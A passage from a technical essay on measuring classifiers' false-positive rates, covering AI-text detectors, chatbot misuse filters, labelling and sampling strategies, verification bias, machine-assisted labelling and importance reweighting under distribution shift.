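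*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested detectors on 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, résumés and novels. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of them, OriginalityAI 0.1% and GPTZero 0.7%. An older open-source detector based on the language model RoBERTa flagged 95%.

They also report rates for each genre, but they tuned the thresholds for these on the same passages (Pangram's was 0.0021 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels), so the rates at a fixed threshold are the better guide. Even the fixed-threshold rates depend on the mix of genres, since novels make up half of the passages and the detectors did worse on short reviews. With tuned thresholds, GPTZero's FPR was 0.5% on novels and 2.4% on Amazon reviews.

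These low rates and the high rates on social media come from different detectors and different texts, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. The detector clearly matters, since Open Pangram flagged 7.9% of the 20,100 control pages and Pangram 4 flagged 0.01%. The text appears to matter too, because Binoculars flagged 3% of English-only web pages from before 2022 but 15% to 21% of Reddit comments from 2019, though the two studies may have used different thresholds. A low FPR on admissions essays is therefore weak evidence about a detector's FPR on comments.

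### Contaminated and reused control sets

A control set may contain a few positives, and when the classifier correctly flags them, they are counted as false positives and inflate the measured FPR. This matters more when the true FPR is low. Dutta and colleagues justify their method by arguing that posts from before January 1, 2019 predate GPT-2, but the comments they tested are from 2019, the year GPT-2 came out. Such contamination hardly matters for RAIDAR's FPR of about 15%, because even if 1% of the comments had been machine-written, the measured rate would have been at most one point too high. With a true FPR of 0.1%, the same contamination could raise the measured rate to about 1.1%.

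In the admissions essays, GPTZero's strictest FPR rose from 0.1% in 2021 to 0.3% in 2022, a difference of roughly ten essays. A handful of applicants using ChatGPT on the last day, or an earlier tool built on GPT-3, could account for this. Pangram's broader FPR rose by 1.2 percentage points in the same year, or about 50 essays. AI use is less likely to explain that rise, because GPTZero's equivalent measure increased by only half as much. The applicants or their writing may have changed instead, in which case even a one-year-old control set would give a slightly wrong FPR.

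Testing a detector on texts it was trained on makes its FPR look too low. Old human writing is an obvious source of negative training examples, and companies seldom publish their training data. Jabarian and Imas took their passages from public collections, such as Amazon and Yelp reviews and the novels on Project Gutenberg, which any developer could have used. Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from Common Crawl, but that collection is also public, so the detector may also have been trained on those pages. The admissions essays were private, so the detectors' developers are very unlikely to have trained on them. The results on those essays are therefore the best evidence that a commercial detector can have an FPR of around 0.1% on real writing.

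Anyone who retrains a classifier on its false positives needs a separate part of the control set for testing. If false positives cluster, for example because a website's template triggers them, a random split will underestimate the FPR on websites the classifier has never seen, because retraining on some of a website's pages also corrects the others. Keeping all of a website's pages on the same side of the split avoids this. Retraining on pages from 2019 and testing on pages from 2021 would also show whether the improvement lasts for two years.

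## Choosing which real inputs to label

A filter against chatbot misuse has no control set, and counting its flags gives only a range for its false-positive rate. To narrow that range, someone has to read real inputs and label them as positive or negative. This is slow, and choosing the inputs poorly can multiply the number of labels needed by more than a thousand.

Suppose a filter in a shadow deployment, where it blocks nothing, receives a million inputs and flags 1,000 of them. Of those flags, 750 are false, but the operator does not know this yet.

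### Random samples

The simplest plan is to draw inputs at random, label them, and count how many of the negatives the filter flagged. The estimate is right on average, but nearly all the labels go to ordinary messages that the filter did not flag. A random sample of 1,000 inputs would contain 0.75 false flags on average, and 47% of such samples would contain none.

A sample with no false flags does not show that the FPR is zero. If the FPR is p, the chance of seeing no false flags among n independent negatives is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

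p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. For 1,000 negatives the limit is 0.3%, four times the filter's real rate of 0.075%.

If the sample contains false flags, the operator can use the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval. Its upper limit is the FPR at which the observed count or lower would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the FPR at which the observed count or higher would occur 2.5% of the time. Three false flags among 1,000 negatives give an interval from 0.06% to 0.87%.

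Many researchers instead use the textbook formula, rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / n). It relies on the central limit theorem, which makes averages of large samples follow a bell curve. In simulations with 100 test questions, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. They drew the true rates evenly from 0 to 1, and the formula does much worse on small rates. They also point out that the interval shrinks to zero width when there are no events. With an FPR of 0.1% and 1,000 negatives, this happens in the 37% of samples that contain no false positives.

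Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson score interval, an approximation that works well for small samples, because the exact interval is usually wider than necessary. An operator who has promised to keep the FPR below some limit might still prefer the exact interval, since its coverage never falls below 95%.

Estimating an FPR to within a tenth of its value takes about 380 false flags, whichever type of confidence interval is used. At an FPR of 0.075%, finding that many means labelling around 510,000 randomly chosen inputs.

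### Zero flags in 495 passages

In 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI ran three commercial detectors of AI-written text on 495 human-written passages of about 500 words each, all from before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the passages. Originality.ai flagged 19 (3.8%), including 16 of the 165 fiction passages.

By the rule of three, the FPR of Pangram or GPTZero on such passages could still be as high as 0.6%. At that rate, a university that checked 50,000 human-written essays would wrongly flag 300. For Originality.ai, the exact interval is about 2.3% to 5.9%.

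The limit of 0.6% assumes that the 495 passages are independent, but they came from 99 writers with five passages each. If something in a writer's style looks machine-made to a detector, it will probably be there in the other four passages too. Survey statisticians handle this by calculating an effective number of independent cases,

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of passages per writer and ρ is the correlation between results for the same writer. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if all five always agree.

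| Correlation within a writer | Effective number of passages | Upper limit on the FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 495 | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 275 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 99 | 3.0% |

An analyst can't estimate ρ from a test with no flags, and so has to take a value from elsewhere. In the admissions essays that Isley and colleagues studied, false positives hardly clustered by applicant, which suggests a low ρ and a limit nearer 0.6% than 3%. The limit applies only to prose like that in Epoch AI's sample, for which a coding agent picked well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. A student's essay may not resemble their work.

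When there are some events to work with, the data can show how much clustering matters. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors. These start from the usual variance and add a term for every pair of results in the same cluster:

SE² = SE²(independent) + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are two results from one cluster and s̄ is the overall average. If results in a cluster tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error 3.05 times the ordinary one, which makes the test about as precise as one with a ninth as many independent questions. The formula is uninformative when there are zero flags, because every term is zero. Bowyer and colleagues also found that even clustered intervals of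 this type are unreliable in small samples.

### Labelling only the flags

Only a flagged input can be a false positive, so if the classifier flags 1,000 of a million inputs, the operator can leave the other 999,000 unread. Suppose reviewers label 400 of the flagged inputs, chosen at random, and find that 300 are negative. Then an estimated 75% of the 1,000 flags, or 750, are false, and the FPR is about 750 in a million, or 0.075%.

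The standard error of the 75% is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 400 × (1 − 400/1,000)) = 1.7 percentage points

The factor in brackets accounts for the 400 of the 1,000 flags whose labels are now known. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 33 flags, or about 0.003 percentage points of FPR. A random sample of all inputs would need about 730,000 labels for the same margin.

The exact FPR is 750 divided by the number of negatives, which depends on how many positives the filter missed. If 250 flags are correct, the number missed has little effect on the FPR but a large effect on the TPR, as the next table shows.

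| Missed positives | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0750% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.0750% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 0.0751% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 0.0758% | 2.4% |

An operator can therefore know the FPR quite precisely but know almost nothing about the TPR. Labelling 1,000 random unflagged inputs would not help much. Even if all of them were negative, by the rule of three, there could still be about 3,000 missed positives, and the TPR could be anything from 8% to 100%.

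The margin of 0.003 points applies only to this batch of a million inputs, because another million from the same users would contain different messages. If false flags occur independently, the margin is about 0.006 points for the filter's long-run FPR and about 0.008 points for a forecast of its FPR on the next million inputs.

Clustering widens the long-run margin further. If flags came in groups of five from the same user, and each group was entirely right or entirely wrong, that margin would be about 0.012 points. The margin for the batch would stay at 0.003 points, because the reviewers drew the 400 flags at random from all 1,000. None of these margins accounts for changes in what people ask.

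### Verification bias

Reviewers who label flagged and unflagged inputs at different rates can't pool the results to estimate the FPR. Suppose they label the 400 flagged inputs and 1,000 random unflagged ones, and find that 300 of the flagged inputs and all of the unflagged ones are negative. Pooling these labels gives an FPR of 300/1,300, or 23%, about 300 times the true rate.

Doctors call this verification bias. They usually biopsy patients with a suspicious scan but not those with a clear one, so a study that counts only biopsied patients overstates both the TPR and the FPR. The standard correction (Begg and Greenes, 1983) assumes that unverified patients have the disease as often as verified patients with the same test result.

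Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate the correction with 500 imaginary patients.

| Scan | Patients | Biopsied | Diseased among those biopsied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Counting only the biopsied patients gives a TPR of 91% and an FPR of 42%. Scaling each row up to its full number of patients corrects the TPR to 57% and the FPR to 9%. The scan therefore misses many cases but raises few false alarms, the opposite of how it looked from the biopsied patients alone.

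Cronin and Vickers consider the correction inadequate when there are few false negatives. If only one, rather than five, of the 40 biopsied patients with a normal scan had been diseased, the corrected TPR would be 87% instead of 57%. But the objection matters little for the FPR, which would fall only from 8.7% to 7.9%.

A more serious worry for an operator is the assumption that reviewers see a random sample of the inputs with each result. If the 400 labelled flags were the ones that users had appealed against, they would probably include too many false flags, and no scaling could correct this. The operator therefore has to draw the sample before users appeal.

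### Dividing inputs by score

Labelling only the flags is a special case of stratified sampling. In general, the operator divides inputs into groups, called strata, labels a random sample from each, and weights the results by the size of the strata:

estimate = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + …

The variance of the estimate is the sum of W²S²/n over the strata, where W is a stratum's share of the inputs, n is its number of labels, and S² is the variance of a single label. S² equals p(1 − p), where p is the error rate among the stratum's labelled inputs. A stratum in which every input has the same label, such as the unflagged inputs, has S = 0 and contributes no uncertainty.

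The flagged inputs can also be divided by score, because a flag just above the threshold is more likely to be false than one with a very high score. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 flags have low scores and 95% of them are false, while the other 400 have high scores and 45% of them are false. The total is still 750 false positives.

| Use of 400 labels | Low-scoring flags | High-scoring flags | 95% margin in false flags |
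|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of flags | about 240 | about 160 | 33 |
| In proportion to size | 240 | 160 | 27 |
| Optimal | 159 | 241 | 24 |

The optimal allocation gives each stratum labels in proportion to W × S, where W is the stratum's share of the population and S is the standard deviation of the outcome within the stratum. Here, it moves labels to the high-scoring flags, where the outcome is less predictable.

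The optimal allocation depends on the error rates the operator is trying to estimate. Kumar and Raj (2016), in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources*, start by labelling a few inputs from each stratum, often ten, and use the results to allocate the remaining labels. Allocating those labels in several rounds, and updating the error-rate estimates after each, cut the variance by up to a further 18%.

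When nearly all the labels in a stratum are the same, a small first round may find only one kind. If ten of the low-scoring flags are labelled, there is a 60% chance that all ten flags are false. The estimated S is then zero, and the formula gives that stratum no more labels in any later round. Adding one imaginary label of each kind to every stratum when calculating S avoids this.

Kumar and Raj tested these plans by estimating classifiers' accuracy on three datasets. On the largest, with about 700,000 texts, bringing the average error down to 1% took 284 labels with random sampling, 218 with allocation in proportion to stratum size, and 118 with equal numbers from each stratum. But on another dataset, equal allocation gave a less precise estimate than random sampling for all but one way of forming the strata. Proportional allocation is safer, because with large strata it can't do worse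 than random sampling.

### Unequal chances of selection

Importance sampling gives an input a higher chance of selection if the classifier seems more likely to have misclassified it. The analyst weights each labelled input by the inverse of its chance of selection, so an input with a 50% chance counts as two and one with a 1% chance counts as 100. The estimate is right on average whatever the chances are, as long as every input the classifier might have misclassified has some chance of selection.

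This is useful when one set of labels is needed for several thresholds. An operator who might lower the threshold can label a larger share of the inputs that score above the current one and a smaller share of those below it, then use the same weighted labels to estimate the FPR at either threshold.

A false positive that had little chance of being selected counts heavily in the estimate. For example, one with a 1% chance of selection adds 100 to an estimated total of 750. The ideal plan would select only false positives, but that would require already knowing the labels, so analysts use the classifier's score to guess which inputs it has wrongly flagged. If the score is misleading, some false positives get very large weights and the estimate becomes erratic.

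In *Low-Shot Validation*, Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021) correct the classifier's scores between batches of labelling. Their method labels ten inputs, fits a curve that converts scores to probabilities, recalculates each input's chance of being selected, and labels a batch twice as large. They tested it on image classifiers for categories that made up at most 0.1% of the images, and it needed up to ten times fewer labels than competing methods.

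They estimated the F1 score, which combines precision and TPR on a scale from 0 to 1. With 100 labels, the estimate had a variance of 0.005, or a standard error of about 0.07, which is small enough to distinguish a good classifier from a bad one but not an F1 of 0.80 from 0.85. They also restricted the early batches to high-scoring inputs, accepting a small bias from leaving out low-scoring positives. This restriction adds no bias to an FPR estimate, provided the restricted set includes every flagged input.

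*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines stratified and importance sampling. The method divides the inputs into strata, gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size, and samples within each stratum with unequal probabilities. The strata ensure that no large group goes unexamined, and the unequal probabilities direct more labels to inputs that the classifier has probably misclassified.

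They compared the methods by repeatedly sampling from six datasets whose labels they already had. The last three columns of the table give each method's efficiency relative to random sampling. An efficiency of 6 means that random sampling would need about six times as many labels to be as precise.

| Dataset | Classifier's error rate | Labels | Stratified | Importance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
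| Proprietary | 0.44% | 500 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Proprietary | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.8 | 9.0 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.65 |
| Digits | 3.78% | 80 | not listed | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The savings are largest where errors are rarest, which is encouraging for anyone measuring a small FPR. The combined method isn't always the best, and some of the differences, such as 4.9 against 4.5, are within simulation noise. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro prove that it beats importance sampling only if the benefit of removing differences between strata outweighs the loss from fixing how many labels each stratum gets. The table shows selected settings from a larger set of trials, but an operator would have to pick a setting in advance.

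These experiments estimated the overall error rate, which includes missed positives, so the methods also had to sample unflagged inputs. For the FPR at one fixed threshold, ignoring the unflagged inputs reduces the number of labels needed by far more than a factor of nine, and the choice of sampling plan only affects how to divide labels among the flagged inputs.

An operator who can label only ten or twenty inputs could try the method in *Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration* (Welinder, Welling and Perona, 2012). It assumes that positives' scores follow one standard curve and negatives' scores another, then fits both curves to all the scores, labelled or not. With ten labels, its estimate came close to the true performance of a pedestrian detector, but for one classifier of handwritten digits the curves fitted badly and the estimate was biased. At an FPR of 0.075%, only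 about one negative in 1,300 scores above the threshold, so a small misfit among the highest-scoring negatives could change the estimate several-fold. The paper's datasets had at most about 2,000 items, too few to test this.

### Machine labels with a human check

A language model can label all 1,000 flags for very little money, but its labels contain mistakes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a small human-labelled sample to measure the average mistake and subtract it:

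estimate = (average machine label over all inputs) − (average of machine label minus human label over the sample)

Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the difference estimator. Its estimates are correct on average even if the machine's labels are biased, as long as the human-labelled sample is drawn at random from the same inputs.

Suppose a language model labels 710 of the 1,000 flagged inputs negative. In a random sample of 400 that humans also labelled, the model labels 280 negative and the humans label 300 negative. The model's count is too low by 20 in 400, or 5% of inputs, so the corrected estimate is 710 + 50 = 760 false flags. The human labels alone give an estimate of 750, which is slightly lower because the model labels 30% of the sample positive but only 29% of all the flagged inputs.

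The estimate's precision depends on how much the differences between machine and human labels vary. If the two disagree on 40 of the 400 inputs, the 95% margin falls from 33 false flags to 24. Without the model, reviewers would have to label about 560 flagged inputs to get the same margin.

For a rare class, the method can increase the number of human labels needed. Suppose the operator wants to estimate the share of positives in all traffic, which is 0.1%, using a model that catches 90% of positives but also labels 1% of negatives as positive. Nearly all of the model's positive labels are wrong. The differences between machine and human labels have about ten times the variance of the human labels, so the operator would need about ten times as many human labels to get the same precision as without the model.

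*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the machine's contribution by a number λ, chosen from the data. With λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels, and with λ = 1 it is the original method. In large samples the result is at least as precise as using human labels alone, but for the 0.1% class even the best λ would cut the variance by only about 7%. Machine labels therefore help with the flags, where positives and negatives are both common, but are nearly useless for finding missed positives in the rest of the traffic.

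Another approach treats the machine as an imperfect test and applies the Rogan-Gladen correction to its labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this is less precise than prediction-powered inference in large samples, and they find the same in simulations. With very few human labels, it can help to limit the machine's TPR and FPR to a plausible range, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does. This reduces the variance but adds a small bias.

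*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that measuring the machine's error rates once and reusing them can give badly wrong results. The bias from using the wrong error rates grows in proportion to 1/J, where J is the machine's TPR minus its FPR. When the language model Mistral Large judged whether answers to biology questions were correct, its J was 0.38 for answers by one model and 0.09 for answers by another. Comparing the two models with a single set of error rates gave a confident result in the wrong direction.

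A machine labeller's error rates depend on the population just as the filter's do, so the human-labelled sample should come from the flags themselves.

### Errors in the human labels

Human reviewers also make mistakes, and labelling more inputs doesn't remove them. Suppose reviewers label 5% of negatives as positive and 5% of positives as negative. If they call 75% of the flags negative, the true share θ satisfies

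0.75 = 0.95θ + 0.05(1 − θ)

so θ is 77.8%, and there are 778 false flags instead of 750. The error of 28 is almost as large as the sampling margin of 33.

Labelling errors distort the estimated FPR more when nearly all flags are correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 flags were false, and reviewers mislabelled 2% of the other 990, they would report about 30 false flags and triple the estimate. Errors on unflagged inputs can distort estimates even more. If reviewers wrongly called 0.5% of those inputs positive, scaling up would add about 5,000 missed positives that don't exist, and a filter's 71% TPR would appear to be 5%.

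Labelling quality can also differ between flagged and unflagged inputs. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test to check positive results than negative ones makes a test look more accurate than it is. A company does something similar if it has experts review flagged inputs and uses a cheaper process for the rest.

A second reviewer can catch some of the mistakes by rechecking a random sample of both positive and negative labels. Rechecking only the flags that the first reviewer called false would find positives mislabelled as negative but miss negatives mislabelled as positive, which pushes the estimated FPR down.

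Some disagreements are about the policy and have no correct answer. If experts could not settle 40 of the 400 labelled flags, the estimate would differ by 100 false flags depending on whether all 40 were counted as positive or negative. This difference is 0.01 percentage points of FPR, three times the sampling margin, and only a clearer definition of a positive would reduce it.

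## Reweighting and resampling the labelled corpus

Labelling a few hundred flags is the surest way to estimate an FPR on real traffic, but it requires a classifier that is already running and reviewers who are allowed to read users' messages. A developer who has neither may still know roughly what the traffic looks like, such as how long the prompts are or which subjects they cover. The developer can then estimate the FPR from the labelled corpus by weighting each negative according to how common similar inputs are in the traffic.

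### The weighted estimate

Let p(x | Y = 0) be the distribution of negatives in the corpus and q(x | Y = 0) their distribution in the target population. The importance weight of a negative x is

w(x) = q(x | Y = 0) / p(x | Y = 0)

The target population's FPR is the total of q(x | Y = 0) over all the inputs that the classifier flags. Since q(x | Y = 0) equals w(x) × p(x | Y = 0), the same total is an average over the corpus's negatives in which a flagged input counts as w(x) and an unflagged one as zero. This gives the estimate

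FPR = Σ wᵢfᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where the sums run over the labelled negatives and fᵢ is 1 if the classifier flags input i and 0 if it does not. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the result between 0 and 1. It also means that the weights only have to be right up to a constant factor.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 negatives. The classifier flags 9 of the 900 short prompts (1%) and 20 of the 100 long ones (20%), so its FPR on the benchmark is 2.9%. In real traffic, 40% of negatives are short and 60% are long. A short prompt's weight is 40/90, or 0.44, and a long one's is 60/10, or 6. The weighted flags add up to 9 × 0.44 + 20 × 6 = 124 and the weights add up to 1,000, so the estimated FPR is 12.4%.

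Anyone who can run the classifier on live traffic can estimate the FPR by counting flags, which is easier and safer than weighting if positives are much rarer than flags. Weighting is more useful before deployment. It is also more useful when positives are about as common as flags, because the flag rate then gives only an upper limit on the FPR. If positives and flags are both rare, the weights can still be nearly right, because the positives barely change the overall mix of traffic.

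### Effective sample size

Weighting makes an estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted examples determine most of it. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same precision:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

For the 1,000 prompts in the example, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (900 × 0.44² + 100 × 6²), or about 265. If the weights average 1, the effective sample size is the actual size divided by (1 + the variance of the weights), as *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out.

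The formula treats the weights as unrelated to the flags. In the example, the prompts with large weights are also the ones whose results vary most, so the loss of precision is greater than the formula gives. The standard error of the 12.4% is about 2.4 percentage points, the same as 190 unweighted prompts would give. The 95% margin is therefore nearly five points either way.

Analysts often reduce an estimate's variance by capping the largest weights or raising all the weights to a power below 1. Both methods move the estimate back towards the benchmark rate.

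| Weights | Estimated FPR | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 2.9% | 1,000 |
| Square roots of the full weights | 6.5% | 714 |
| Full weights, capped at 3 | 9.1% | 455 |
| Full weights | 12.4% | 265 |

If the benchmark had only 10 long prompts instead of 100, each would have a weight of 60, and the effective sample size would be 28. One more flagged long prompt would raise the estimate by six percentage points. *Causal Judge Evaluation* recommends reporting the largest weight's share of the total as a warning that a single prompt can change the estimate this much.

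Effective sample sizes can shrink even further in practice. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) reweights stored answers to estimate how well a language model would do if it could pick the best of N attempts. As N rose from 1 to 512, the effective sample size fell from 3,973 prompts to about 10, and only 0.5% of the prompts had any weight. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) treats an effective share below one half as a warning sign. The example here falls below that level, at 26%, while 115 of the paper's 120 comparisons stayed above it.

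### Known groups

Poststratification, which Visokay and colleagues used for web pages, weights the corpus by groups whose shares of the target population are known. The method multiplies each group's FPR in the corpus by the group's share of the target's negatives, then adds up the results to estimate the target's FPR. The calculation for short and long prompts was an example.

Reweighting by group relies on the classifier flagging inputs within a group about equally often in both populations. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar condition: matching a subgroup's share is enough if the populations differ only in how common that subgroup is and the error rate is roughly constant inside and outside it. If all long prompts form one group, for example, the padded coding requests of Kramár and colleagues may be a poor guide to contracts of the same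 length, whatever the weights. Dividing long prompts into code and contracts would help, but would leave fewer labelled examples in each group.

The groups should therefore separate inputs that the classifier flags at different rates. Grouping by a trait that differs between corpus and traffic but is unrelated to flagging, such as the date of a message, only makes the weights more uneven.

An operator may know that 60% of prompts are long and 30% are not in English, but not how many are both. The method of Amoukou and colleagues finds the weights that match such totals while staying as close to equal as possible. Each weight is proportional to

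exp(ξ₁φ₁(x) + ξ₂φ₂(x) + …)

where each φ is a trait of the input, such as 1 for a long prompt and 0 for a short one, and the numbers ξ are chosen to make the totals match. No weights can match a target average outside the range of the corpus, such as an average length of 50,000 tokens when the longest labelled prompt has 10,000. Matching an average may also be too little. Amoukou and colleagues give the example of one population with values of −2 and 2 and another with values of −1 and 1. Both average zero, but half of the first population lies above a threshold of 1.5 and none of the second does. They therefore match the share of inputs in each of ten ranges of every trait. They designed the method for tables of meaningful features rather than raw text.

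If the target shares are guesses, showing the result for several guesses helps. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) does this for a weighted accuracy score that gives 40% of the weight to one mathematics test and the rest to three other tests. In the example of short and long prompts, each increase of ten percentage points in the share of long prompts adds 1.9 percentage points to the FPR.

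### Weights from a second classifier

With free text, an analyst may not know which traits matter. Estimating the distribution of inputs in each population and dividing one by the other tends to work poorly, according to *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, because estimating a distribution is hard. A common alternative is to train a second classifier to tell corpus inputs from target inputs, which only requires knowing where each input came from.

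Let c(x) be the probability that the second classifier gives for x coming from the target. Among inputs like x, the odds of coming from the target depend on how common such inputs are in each population and on how many inputs the analyst took from each. Removing the effect of the sample sizes leaves the weight:

w(x) = (number from corpus / number from target) × c(x) / (1 − c(x))

*Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) derives this from Bayes' theorem, following earlier work by Bickel and colleagues (2007). Suppose the analyst combines the 1,000 benchmark negatives with 10,000 real prompts. Of the long prompts, 100 come from the benchmark and 6,000 from traffic, so the odds that a long prompt came from traffic are 60 to 1. Multiplying these odds by 1,000/10,000 gives a weight of 6, as before.

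Weighting by this ratio goes back to Shimodaira (2000), who used it in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* to fit models to data from a different distribution. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, used the weights to estimate a model's error. They proved that the weighted estimate is almost unbiased under covariate shift for any model and any way of scoring mistakes, including a simple count. In one simulation, the versions of a model chosen using weighted error estimates had an average test error of 0.077, compared with 0.356 for those chosen using unweighted estimates.

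The proof assumes that the analyst knows the true ratio, and estimated ratios do not always work as well. In *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems*, Naranjo-Alcazar, Mesaros and colleagues (2026) took 1,620 labelled sound recordings, treated only a selected subset as labelled, and used it to estimate a classifier's accuracy on the full set. Weights from a second classifier worked well when the subset was chosen to make the recordings as different from one another as possible. The weights overcorrected when the subset contained typical examples from clusters of similar recordings, and made no correction when it contained the recordings the audio classifier was least sure about.

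That last failure is a concern for benchmarks of hard negatives, because people also choose those inputs for their difficulty. An analyst who selected the labelled inputs at random from the traffic, even with unequal chances, can avoid the problem by using the known chances of selection, as in importance sampling.

### Resampling and the bootstrap

If the software does not accept weights, the analyst can instead draw a new sample from the labelled negatives, with replacement, giving each one a chance proportional to its weight. The FPR on the new sample equals the weighted estimate on average, but resampling adds some noise. In the example, the noise from 1,000 draws has a standard error of about one percentage point, which raises the total standard error from 2.4 to 2.6 points. With 100,000 draws, the increase is negligible.

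A resampled set contains less information than its size suggests. About 600 of the 1,000 draws would be copies of the same 100 long prompts, each appearing about six times. Treating the 1,000 draws as independent prompts would give a 95% margin of error of two percentage points instead of nearly five.

The bootstrap uses resampling to measure uncertainty. The analyst draws a sample of the same size as the original, with replacement and with equal probability for each example, and recalculates the estimate. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the estimates gives an approximate 95% confidence interval. To include the uncertainty in the weights, the analyst must also resample the unlabelled target inputs and retrain the second classifier each time. If inputs come in clusters, such as several prompts from one user, each draw should take a whole cluster.

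Uncertainty in the weights matters little when there are only a few large groups. If the 60% share of long prompts came from a random sample of only 200 real prompts, the total standard error in the example would rise from 2.4 to 2.5 points. Weights from a second classifier can be far less certain.

The bootstrap can only reuse the examples it has, so, like the textbook formula, it gives an interval of zero width if the classifier flagged none of the labelled negatives. If the corpus has ten long prompts and two are flagged, about 11% of the repetitions that draw ten long prompts would include neither of the flagged ones, and the estimate would vary across repetitions from almost zero to several times its usual value. The interval also doesn't account for errors in the assumptions behind the weights.

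### Traffic as a stand-in for negatives

The correct weight compares negatives with negatives, but the target inputs have no labels. Bayes' theorem shows what is missing:

w(x) = [q(x) / p(x)] × [q(Y = 0 | x) / p(Y = 0 | x)] × a constant

A second classifier can estimate the first bracket by comparing the whole corpus, positives included, with all the traffic. The second bracket depends on the labels of target inputs, and unlabelled data contain no information about those labels, as *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (2022) stresses. Under covariate shift the second bracket equals 1, so comparing the whole corpus with the traffic gives the right weights.

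But builders of a corpus often add positives, which breaks this assumption wherever the input does not determine the label. Suppose again that a filter flags every message mentioning explosives. Of the 10,000 messages in the corpus, 1,000 mention explosives, and half of those are positive. In 10,000 messages of real traffic, 100 mention explosives, and only five of those are positive. No other message is positive in either population. The filter's true FPR on the traffic is 95 out of 9,995, or 0.95%. If the corpus is weighted to match the traffic in the share of all messages that mention explosives, the estimate is only 0.50%, because the weighting assumes that half of the explosives messages in the traffic are positive, as in the corpus.

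The analyst can instead compare only the corpus's negatives with the traffic, treating all the traffic as negative. In this example, that gives an estimate of 1.0%, very close to the true rate. This method works when positives are rare, as they are for most misuse filters, and it does not require the probability of a label given the input to be the same in the corpus and the traffic.

Weighting the corpus's human essays to match the mix of all real-world essays fails for detectors of AI-written text. Suppose 10% of human-written essays are highly polished, and a detector wrongly flags 10% of those and 1% of the others, for an FPR of 1.9%. If 30% of all essays are AI-written and 90% of those are polished, polished essays make up 34% of the total. Weighting the human essays to match that share would give an estimated FPR of 4.1%. If polished essays also made up 10% of the human essays in the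 corpus, the unweighted estimate would have been correct, and the weighting would have more than doubled it.

Positives can also be rare overall but common in the group that produces most of the false positives. If that group is questions about weapons, which make up 0.1% of traffic, and half of them are positive, then treating all traffic as negative doubles the group's weight and nearly doubles the estimated FPR.

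### Inputs that the corpus lacks

Reweighting changes only how much each example in the corpus counts, so it cannot represent a kind of input that the corpus does not contain. In Fomin's experiments on malicious-prompt detection, the FPR was 17.4% on company emails and between 0.4% and 7.6% on the other four harmless datasets. No weighting of those four datasets could have given an estimate above 7.6%. Fomin also retrained the detector with different weights for datasets, attack categories or classes, but this never improved its performance and changed it by at most one percentage point.

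The gap is easy to see with named groups, because some group has a share of the traffic but no labelled examples. If a second classifier supplies the weights, it reveals the gap by separating the labelled data from the traffic almost perfectly. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, ran into this problem with language models that judge whether answers are correct. They wanted to convert the judges' scores into accurate probabilities on a new task, using labels from another task and weights based on the words in the questions. When they constructed a shift that met the assumptions, weighting cut the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome from 0.324 to 0.256, as much as the true weights did. On real pairs of tasks, this error was 0.362 both with and without weights.

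The second classifier had a median AUROC of 1.0 on these pairs, so it gave all the labelled questions similar, very low odds of coming from the new task. Dividing these odds by their average produced nearly equal weights, and the effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24. A high effective sample size can therefore mean that the weighting failed, rather than that it was unnecessary.

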